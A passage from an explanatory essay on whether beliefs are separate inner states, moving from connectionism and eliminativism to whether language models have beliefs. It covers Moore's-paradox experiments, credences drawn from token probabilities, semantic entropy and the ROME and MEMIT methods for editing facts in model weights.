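Egan's best evidence is that by the age of six or seven, children can competently explain what people do by what they believe and want, yet show no sign of having any view about how these states are built. Folk psychology could still be false on her account. It would be false if Martians moved most people's limbs and mouths by remote control, because those people's own beliefs would not cause what they did. Neuroscientists are unlikely to discover anything about memory that comes close to that.

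Egan applies the same reasoning to the parts of beliefs. Martin Davies had argued that someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and does the same for Elmer, uses a single grasp of the concept *bachelor*, so a single inner mechanism must produce both inferences. Distributed networks often have no such mechanism. Paul Smolensky described patterns in these networks for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar that overlap without sharing any one component that means "coffee". Egan replies that common sense assumes the two inferences use the same ability, and that scientists have to find out what that ability consists in.

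Dennett finds beliefs in patterns of behaviour rather than in separate inner items, so on his theory a discovery about how the brain stores information could not show that there are no beliefs. *True Believers* contrasts two views of having a belief. On one, it is like having a virus, an objective matter of what is inside a person. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), Dennett agrees with the eliminativists that folk psychology could in principle turn out to need revision, but disagrees with them about how likely this is. He regards folk psychology as a craft. The University of Hong Kong's *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism* explains this by comparing it with folk physics. People jump out of the way when water runs across a table, unless the table has a raised edge, and they are usually right to, even though the same know-how misleads them about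 siphons.

On Dennett's view, findings in neuroscience could not show that people lack beliefs, but Alice's case becomes puzzling. She walks to the same office at the same time whichever wish moved her, and if having a wish is only a matter of patterns in her behaviour, there may be no fact about which one did. Scott Sehon accepts a similar consequence in *Connectionism and the causal theory of action explanation* (1998). He agrees that mental states could not be separate causes in certain networks, and argues that everyday explanations of action were never causal. But people distinguish between a reason Alice had for going and the reason she went, and it is hard to explain the difference without saying that one of them moved her.

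### One belief at work among many

Other critics try to show that a single belief can cause an action even in a distributed network. Under a test Andy Clark proposed, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich illustrates it with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. He wouldn't have called if he hadn't believed that there had been a crash, but he would have called even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. We can apply the test without finding either belief in his brain.

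Stich objects that Clark's test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train wasn't a cause. The objection succeeds, but the problem isn't limited to beliefs or networks. If two children throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it anyway. We still call the first stone the cause because we can trace its path to the glass. The question is whether a distributed network contains anything we can trace in a similar way.

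Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, think that pieces of information stored across the same units and connections can still act separately. They read Ramsey and his co-authors as assuming that whenever the units and connections that store one piece of information are active, everything else stored there is active too, and they present a network as a counterexample. The counterexample works only if the same features are both distributed across the network and separately active, rather than some being distributed and others separately active.

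Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, distinguishes distributed from superposed storage. Storage is distributed if one piece of information is spread over many connections, and superposed if the same connections store many pieces. Distribution alone poses no difficulty for the idea of separate beliefs, since a word processor can scatter one sentence over many memory addresses and still delete it without changing the others. Any difficulty comes from superposition, and Haybron uses an account based on Clark's to argue that even superposed information can explain what a network does.

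Ramsey and colleagues also leave a gap in their account of their own network. They consider whether the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern of activation that the sentence produces in the four hidden units. They reject this because beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas the network has at most one pattern at a time. They then consider whether the belief might be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions do last, but they see no way to say that one disposition contributed to an answer while another did not.

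However, a theorist could use both ideas. Egan sees no reason to treat lasting beliefs and beliefs in use alike, and Fodor doesn't treat them alike either. Clouseau's lasting belief about the train could be a disposition that contributes to his conclusion by producing a thought about the train as he reasons. The small network could never show this, because it goes straight from a question to an answer with no reasoning steps in between. A network that reasoned in steps might produce a pattern for the train and none for the hotel, even if it stored both facts in the same weights. This account wouldn't cover a belief that influenced Clouseau without coming to mind, but it would clarify what we ordinarily mean when we ask what he inferred his conclusion from.

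### Numbers, kettles and boilers

Churchland also drew a comparison that other philosophers have used to defend belief. Physicists describe things with what he calls "numerical attitudes", such as having a mass of *n* kilograms or a temperature of *n* kelvins. Their laws rely on relations between the numbers. For example, a body with mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Folk psychology similarly relies on relations between propositions. For example, we predict that someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will come to believe that *q* unless she is confused or distracted. Churchland concluded that folk psychology is a theory, and could therefore be false.

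Numbers used in measurement aren't parts of the things they describe. The water in a kettle can be at 80 degrees Celsius without containing the number 80. On a measurement-theoretic view of belief, "believes that it's sunny outside" picks out a state of a person much as "is at 80 degrees" picks out a state of the water. Robert Matthews has developed this idea at length, and his *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* lists Churchland, Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson among the idea's sources. In *The measure of mind* (1994), he considers how the comparison threatens the usual assumption that believing is a relation to something, since being at 80 degrees is hardly a matter of being related to a number.

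A scale works because some relations between numbers match relations between the things measured, so that a higher number goes with hotter water. Other relations, such as ratios between Celsius temperatures, match nothing in the water. Water at 80 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as water at 40, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 176 and 104, which have a different ratio. A theorist who treats sentences as a scale for beliefs therefore has to ask which features of a sentence correspond to features of the belief. The word order in "sunny and windy" presumably doesn't.

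The comparison undermines the inference from our using a sentence to describe a believer to there being a sentence inside the believer. There could still be one. A digital thermostat set to 20 degrees stores a numeral, and a brain might likewise store a sentence that matches the one we use to describe it.

The water in a kettle has only one temperature at a time, so it is less clear how one measurement could correspond to many beliefs. The nearest equivalent of a belief report is perhaps "The water is above 70 degrees", because many reports of this form are true of the same water. This fits Stalnaker's view that a total belief state is a single state that makes many reports true. But water doesn't behave differently because someone measured it in Fahrenheit, whereas Bruner's card sorters were slower when their instructions contained "not" twice. So something about the wording was part of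 the sorters' own state, at least for a few minutes, and not just part of the scale used to describe them.

The comparison is hardest to defend when we ask which of two beliefs caused an action. A boiler might have two safety switches, one triggered by temperature and the other by pressure, either of which can shut it down. If both gauges pass their limits and the boiler shuts down, the readings describe its state correctly but don't show which switch acted first. An engineer would have to examine the mechanism to find out. Similarly, a list of everything Clouseau believes doesn't show which belief led him to suspect the butler. If anything settles that, it has to be something about how his mind works.

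Now suppose the boiler has a single sensor that responds to a mixture of heat and pressure. The engineer's question may then have no answer, but the boiler was still too hot and the pressure too high. If Clouseau's brain similarly blends what he knows about the hotel and the train, we would be wrong to say that he relied on one and not the other. He would still believe that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service.

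## What must be assumed to read a belief off a model's answer?

Inspector Clouseau can tell us that he thinks the hotel is closed. Unless we suspect him of lying, we conclude that he believes it, however his brain stores the information. People draw the same conclusion about chatbots. When a chatbot answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it seems natural to say that it believes this. The conclusion relies on four assumptions:

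1. The answer is a meaningful sentence.
2. The sentence expresses the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
3. In producing the sentence, the chatbot sincerely asserts that proposition.
4. The chatbot believes what it sincerely asserts.

None of these assumptions refers to an inner sentence, so the conclusion doesn't require a sentence-level psychology. Such a psychology might still help explain why an assumption holds. The first two assumptions are fairly easy to defend, and most of the disagreement about chatbots concerns the other two.

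### Meaning without a mind

If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), call the copy's meaning derivative because it comes from words a person wrote. They ask whether a language model's output could be meaningful in the same way. The obvious difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before.

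Lederman and Mahowald consider two very simple programs. One picks words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet, since it is a copy of a word that did. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words in that order. The other program swaps the names in a sentence that someone wrote, so it might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. Some grammatical sentences are nonsense, however, so Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model's sentences are meaningful if the model reliably passes on a further feature of its training text, which is that a reader of English could understand it.

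On this view, a model's answer can be meaningful even if the model has no psychology. The proposition it expresses depends on the context as well as the words. "Canberra" expresses one proposition in answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and another in answer to "Where did you go on holiday?" The context can also be a story. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The completed sentence is true in Tolkien's novels, but nobody would infer from it that the model believes the Shire exists. To infer a belief from a proposition, we also need to know what the model is doing when it produces the sentence.

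### Asserting something or reading it aloud

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence could easily be true, since people forget things. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. If that is right, the absurdity should disappear when someone only reads the words aloud.

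*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. The study used eleven models with publicly available weights, from three families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. It made three sentences from each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The prompt asked the model to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and then asked whether what Robin said made sense. Each model answered both with and without first writing out its reasoning.

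Overall, the models approved most often of the sentences with "but that's okay", less often of Moore's kind of sentence, and least often of the plain contradictions. The only exception was Haiku when it reasoned first. People rank the three in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentence, or putting other material between its two halves, did not make any family of models more likely to approve of it, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

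Zheng and colleagues then put the same sentence in a new situation, where a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". For comparison, they also used the classroom setting for the harmless sentence and for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half isn't on the worksheet. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the classroom setting changed the average share of answers saying that Robin made sense.

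| What Robin says in the classroom | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

Most models therefore distinguished a sentence that Robin asserts from one she merely reads out. The last experiment tested whether they did so by reasoning about Robin's beliefs. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely she was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the model what she had said and asked how likely each situation was. If a model derived its second set of answers from its first, it would link Moore's sentence only to situations in which it had rated Robin likely to say it.

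Most models' predictions didn't match their explanations. Suppose that Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but believes it is open. Many models predicted that she would say it was open, and ruled out "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Yet when they were told that she had said exactly this, they treated the same situation as a possible explanation. Without reasoning, this mismatch occurred in 2 to 34 percent of the situations where it could have, depending on the family of models. With reasoning, it rose to 27 to 58 percent. Moore's name appeared in more than 89 percent of the written reasoning from one family and from Haiku, which suggests why. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

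The study is good evidence that models can tell whether someone else is asserting something or only reading it aloud. It is weaker evidence about whether a model's own answers are assertions, because the models judged only Robin. Their failure to reason consistently about her doesn't show that their own answers aren't assertions, since a four-year-old can sincerely assert something without being able to work out what assertion requires of other people.

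Sentence-level theorists can explain what makes Robin's words an assertion by looking at what produces them. When she asserts that the gate is closed, her words come partly from an inner sentence with that meaning, which she has accepted, whereas when she reads from the worksheet, they come from the words on the page. State-level theorists can draw the same distinction by looking at what else Robin is ready to do. If she is asserting that the gate is closed, she will normally leave by another route. The same test could apply to a chatbot that gives Canberra as the capital and then has to book someone a flight to the national parliament. An inner sentence would therefore help to explain assertion, but it isn't necessary for doing so. On either account, one answer is too little evidence of belief, especially since chatbots will play a character on request.

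### Pierre and his two cities

Suppose that a chatbot's answer is an assertion. To conclude that the chatbot believes it, we need something like the principle of disquotation, which Kripke (1979) discusses in *A Puzzle about Belief*. Its weaker form is the one that lets us find out what the woman from Perth believes by asking her, and it runs only from sincere, reflective assent to belief. A stronger form, which Kripke limits to speakers who are not reticent, works in both directions:

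*A speaker is disposed to sincere, reflective assent to "p" if and only if she believes that p.*

Assent in this sense is an outward act, like nodding or saying yes, so the principle is not about sentences in the speaker's head. To apply it, we need an independent way to recognise sincerity. If "sincerely" just means that the speaker believes what she says, we would have to know what a chatbot believes before we could apply the principle to it. With people, we can look for a motive to lie or see whether they act on what they say. We know much less about what would count as insincerity in a chatbot.

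The stronger form is even harder to apply, because it lets us infer that a speaker lacks a belief when she doesn't assent. Developers train chatbots to decline certain questions, which makes them reticent in roughly Kripke's sense. A wrong answer can also have little to do with belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" to a failure of perception, because a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters.

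Kripke's best-known example raises a problem even for a sincere speaker. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful city called Londres and assents to "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to London and picks up English from the people around him. He doesn't like what he sees and doesn't realise that this city is Londres. He now assents to "London is not pretty" in English, but still assents to "Londres est jolie" in French.

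The French version of the disquotation principle implies that "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true. Kripke adds a translation principle: a true sentence remains true when translated into another language. So it is true that Pierre believes that London is pretty. But Pierre does not assent to the English sentence "London is pretty", and he isn't being reticent. By the stronger form of disquotation, he does *not* believe that London is pretty, so our description of him contradicts itself.

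With the weaker form, we avoid contradicting ourselves, but we have to say that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. This seems unfair to Pierre, who in Nathan Salmón's telling scrupulously avoids contradicting himself. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues instead that Pierre's assent does not justify attributing either belief to him.

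Pierre is no harder to understand than the astronomer who had two names for Venus, and theorists on both sides can describe him the same way. The difficulty arises when we use what he says to report what he believes.

Chatbots can also give conflicting answers to the same question in French and in English. Pierre's answers conflict because he doesn't know that Londres is London. A chatbot may correctly translate "Londres" as "London" and still give conflicting answers, which then need a different explanation. Answers also vary within a single language. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that models give different probabilities to their answers when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Both questions use the same names for the director and the film, so an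 unrecognized second name can't explain the difference. A chatbot's answer may reflect only the phrasing of the question, and not a stable opinion of the kind Pierre has about each city as he knows it.

### Why a word's probability is not a credence

Instead of relying on a single answer, a researcher can look at the probabilities from which the model picks its words. These are probabilities of tokens, whereas credences are in propositions, so the researcher can't simply treat them as the model's credences, even though both are numbers between 0 and 1. Millière and Buckner call the difficulty of getting from token probabilities to credences the "bridging problem".

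The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to the next word after two different prompts.

| "The capital of Australia is" | | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | Yes | 0.93 |
| the | 0.20 | Correct | 0.02 |
| located | 0.10 | Probably | 0.03 |
| Sydney | 0.02 | No | 0.01 |
| all other words | 0.08 | all other words | 0.01 |

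The 0.60 from the first prompt is the probability that the text continues with "Canberra", not the model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Most of the remaining probability belongs to words that are compatible with Canberra's being the capital. "The", for instance, could begin "the city of Canberra".

The second prompt looks more promising, because it asks about the proposition directly. Keeling and Street consider three ways to get a credence from such a prompt. The simplest is to use the probability of "Yes", which is 0.93. But "Correct" is just as much an affirmative answer, so we might add up all the words that mean yes:

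*0.93 + 0.02 = 0.95*

This sum ignores the fact that some probability always goes to words that have nothing to do with the question. Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke". We could leave such words out and divide the probability of the affirmative words by the total for the affirmative and negative ones:

*0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99*

Keeling and Street reject this too. "Yes" and "No" counted, unlike "triangle", because they express an attitude to the proposition. "Probably" also expresses one, so it ought to count, but it isn't clear how. The word conveys a moderately high degree of confidence, while its own probability in the example is only 0.03, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine these two scales into one number. Even if there were a way, a different wording of the question would probably give a different result.

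A sentence-level theorist could suppose that the model contains mental sentences, and that it stores "Canberra is the capital of Australia" with a number representing its confidence. That number would be a definite credence to look for, but we would still need to know how it affects the probability of "Yes", which is the bridging problem again. State-level theorists face the same problem. They get a credence by adding up the probabilities of possibilities, and the possible continuations of a text are not those possibilities.

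Two other common methods are to ask the model how confident it is, or to ask the original question many times and count the answers. The stated confidence is itself sampled at random from several likely tokens, so a model that reports 75 percent now may report 90 percent next time. Asking repeatedly averages out some of this variation. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts, a researcher might infer a credence of about 0.95 in that answer.

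The count depends on how the program picks words, however, and the user can change this with a setting called *temperature*. The network first computes a score *x* for each token. With temperature *T*, the program turns the score of token *k* into a probability as follows:

*p(k) = e^(x(k)/T) / Σ e^(x(i)/T)*

The probability of a model's answer depends on temperature, a setting the user can adjust. If one answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and its only rival has 0.2, the favourite rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at temperature 2. But if the model has a credence, it can hardly change when a user adjusts a setting. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, which is typically the value in training, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think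 that the frequency of an answer matches a credence.

Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their confidence, and the researchers point out that a model could give well-calibrated estimates, right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent, just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model might have a real degree of confidence that its estimates could misreport. Even so, Keeling and Street think that most of these attributions could be wrong.

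### Counting answers by what they mean

Different words can express the same answer, and this part of the bridging problem has a good solution. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect confabulations, which are made-up answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might well give a different one next time. The method is to ask the same question about ten times and sort the answers into groups. A second language model or a specialised program puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each entails the other. The more evenly the answers spread over different groups, the more uncertain the model is.

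Entropy is the standard measure of this spread. If *P(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, then:

*H = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)*

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. If we treat each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is about 1.76 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If we group the answers by meaning, nine are for Canberra and one is for Sydney, and the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about how to phrase the answer.

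Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and models, using models that are now old, such as LLaMA 2. They scored it by how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy over the exact wording averaged 0.691.

The method groups sentences that entail each other, without looking for an inner sentence. Sentences in a group are true in the same possibilities, so each group comes close to a proposition as Stalnaker understands it. But the groups depend on someone's judgement about which differences matter. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method grouped these separately and treated the model as uncertain, though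 for most purposes the answers agree. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic grouping by mutual entailment with a person's grouping of the same answers. Agreement scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 across several measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some versions of the method use the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that slight changes to a model can shift these probabilities considerably.

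It is also unclear what high or low entropy implies about belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no "stable underlying semantic belief". The model may lack one, but a model with a stable credence of 0.5 in each of two answers might also alternate between them. Low entropy is ambiguous too. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method misses errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them. This is hardly a defect for someone looking for beliefs, since a false belief would show up as a consistent error. But a model will also complete "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star" nearly every time, and that consistency doesn't come from any belief about stars.

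### Do chatbots believe their answers?

Shanahan's December 2022 paper is an early and influential argument for caution. He compares Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple question-answering system that gives the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to inform her. The system has no such intention, so Shanahan rejects the assumption that its answer is an assertion like Bob's. He also distinguishes the system from the bare language model inside it, which only predicts how a text will continue. Some of the sequences it predicts express propositions, but Shanahan says these are special only to the people who read them. In his view, "knowing" that the word "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing anything about Burundi.

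That last point is correct, and it is another form of the bridging problem. But inferring from it that the model can't also keep track of what is true would be the redescription fallacy. Whether the model does so is a question for experiments. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. In 2022 he answered no for a simple chatbot, because it had no way to check its words against the world or against other people's opinions. Many chatbots can now check an answer by searching the web or running a program, so his argument is weaker for them.

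In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) assume that we can simply observe that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it, much as we observe this in people. Shanahan rejects this assumption. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, answering is an action that makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT answers also justifies attributing such a network to it. Cappelen and Dever don't think chatbots' mistakes defeat the argument, because children also invent things and give irrelevant replies, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

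The argument is weakest where it moves from answering to believing. A quiz contestant who guesses "Canberra" has answered the question, but she doesn't believe that Canberra is the capital. She must have some beliefs, for example about the rules of the quiz, and the argument may show that a chatbot that really answers questions has some too. It doesn't show that the chatbot believes any particular answer. Grzankowski and colleagues defend the more modest position that people's habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots gives us some reason to do so, unless we find evidence against it in a particular case. Their reason is that believing something doesn't require anything as demanding as consciousness.

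Lederman and Mahowald approach the question of belief by asking how a model's words get their meaning. A model can make up a name for something new. The name can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. Its reference is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions, because the model can then introduce a name the way people do. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that *if* interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, since beliefs would explain this behaviour well. They do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent.

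Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), examine the last assumption by asking whether models have two things they would need in order to have beliefs: inner states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. They argue that models have the first, because patterns of activation carry information about the world and affect what the model produces, and training has selected them for doing so. They are less sure about the second. Beliefs work together with goals to produce action, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A chatbot's behaviour in games suggests that they might be, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this decisive. Their conclusion doesn't depend on mental sentences.

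Schwitzgebel thinks that we can do without most of the four assumptions. In his view, full-fledged belief involves conscious experience, and he expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine has that. He therefore introduces "belief\*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, for a state that has everything belief has except the conscious part. A model believes\* that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it meets roughly these conditions:

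- It consistently gives that answer when someone asks.
- It often produces the same information when another question depends on it.
- It rarely produces anything that contradicts the answer or sounds like ignorance.
- It combines the answer with other things it believes\* to reach obvious conclusions.
- It goes on doing all this until it receives evidence against the answer.

It doesn't matter whether the model's outputs are really assertions, or what inside the model produces them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) similarly calls belief a "shallow" concept, one that applies to a system largely regardless of how it works inside.

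In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time did not believe\* most of what they produced, though they came close with common knowledge such as the capital of France. Since his conditions concern only what a model does, a later model could meet them for the periodic table just by being more reliable. He doesn't expect a sharp line between what a model believes\* and what it merely produces, and he thinks how strictly we apply the conditions should depend on how we want to use the answer.

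## Do language models store facts as separate pieces?

A model could meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* no matter how it stores information. Researchers can investigate the storage by changing one fact in a model and checking what else changes, which nobody can do with people.

Suppose a researcher gets a model to answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. If the model stores facts as a list of sentences, she has replaced one entry. Other entries, such as "The Australian parliament is in Canberra", stay the same and may now conflict with the new one. But accepted sentences serve as premises, so the model should give new answers to questions it answers by reasoning from the new sentence. If the model has something more like a map, there is no single entry to replace, and moving the capital should change many answers at once. Stalnaker's definition is the strictest, since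 a subject that believes Sydney is the capital must also believe everything that follows from it. If the model answers "Sydney" to one question but answers the rest as before, a state-level theorist would say that its belief has hardly changed, or has changed in only one fragment.

Both accounts therefore predict some wider effects. They disagree about whether there has to be a separate item to change.

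### Rewriting one fact in the weights

The best-known method for changing a single fact comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, being located in, and Seattle. To find where a model retrieves the object, they use a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

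1. The first run is a normal one on "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the second run they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so that the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
3. In the third run they add the noise again but restore the saved activations at one token in one layer, to see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

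They tried this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, mattered much more at that token than attention did.

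Meng and colleagues concluded that these feed-forward parts work like a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key, goes in. The network multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*, and gets another list, the value, which carries information about the subject. Their editing method, ROME, changes the value for one key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

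1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the results to get the key *k*.
2. Search for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", while changing its continuations of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Adjust *W* so that *k* produces *v*, with the least possible disturbance to other keys.

A toy memory with two weights shows how the last step can work. Suppose the weights are 4 and 2. One key adds them, which gives 6, and another subtracts the second from the first, which gives 2. To change the first value to 10 and keep the second at 2, we can set the weights to 6 and 4, since 6 + 4 = 10 and 6 − 4 = 2. Both weights have changed, and both help to produce both values, but only one value is different. ROME does this for a whole matrix with the formula

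*Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ*

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and *Λ* is proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. In the toy memory, the formula adds 2 to each weight. A network can thus store many facts in the same weights, and someone can still change one fact at a time. Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument gave reason to doubt that this was possible.

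Real edits are less clean than the toy one, but they work well. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a truth with a falsehood. The edited model almost always preferred the false answer, including on 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary further training on the falsehood reduced that figure to 40.4 percent. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

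### Editing a fact where it doesn't seem to be

If ROME replaces a stored fact, it should work best where the model stores that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT can edit successfully in layers 4 to 9, but causal tracing located many of these facts in other layers. At layer 6, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to that layer and how well the edit worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

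ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer Meng and colleagues tried except the last. They had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, which would explain part of this result. But an edit may also work by overriding a fact instead of replacing it. A strong enough signal for "Paris" in layer 6 could outweigh whatever the model has about Seattle, wherever that is. ROME's success therefore shows that a network can hold a fact that someone can change separately, but it is much weaker evidence that the network stored its own facts that way during training.

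### Prince's new sibling

Paraphrases are an easy test because the model only has to give the same fact again. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced harder tests, called RippleEdits, and found that edits often fail to carry over to related facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the tests with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded it.

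*SUIT* (2025) reports how two other editing methods performed on 100 edits. The table gives the share of correct answers and uses Prince as the example throughout.

| What the question asks for | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Prince's sibling, with another name for Prince | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.00 | 0.00 |
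| Something else that follows logically from the edit | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| An unrelated fact about Prince | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Scores of exactly zero may reflect a problem with the questions, but other tests support the same conclusion. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5 percent of direct questions correctly but only 12.5 percent of questions that needed a further step. The paper calls the results "orphaned facts", which a model can recall but not reason with.

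An orphaned fact fits neither account well. A sentence in Fodor's belief box would be available as a premise, and a change to a map would show up wherever someone consulted that part of it. But the failure may come from the editing method. To find the profession of Prince's sibling, a network that doesn't write out its reasoning has to identify the sibling in an earlier layer and look up the profession in a later one. If it identifies the sibling too late, the layers that could have supplied the profession have already run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, almost doubling it, though the edits became less specific and the text less natural.

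Ordinary training can cause a similar problem. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that fine-tuning (further training on new text) stores a fact in a form suited to giving an answer, whereas the second step of reasoning needs a representation of a person or thing that it can look up. In the paper's experiments, the model combined new facts stored in the second form with other facts more often than it combined facts it already knew. On this account, fine-tuning leaves information in a form that one process can use and another can't, much as Rosenschein's machines can carry information that no circuit is set up to act on.

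Another remedy is to edit the related facts too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this. Its average score on multi-step questions was 9.4 percent higher than that of the best competing method, with an advantage of 6.3 percent on two-step questions and 15.8 percent on four-step ones. The method is useful, but it is also how someone would update a list of sentences, by correcting each line that the change affects.

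### Facts that work in one direction

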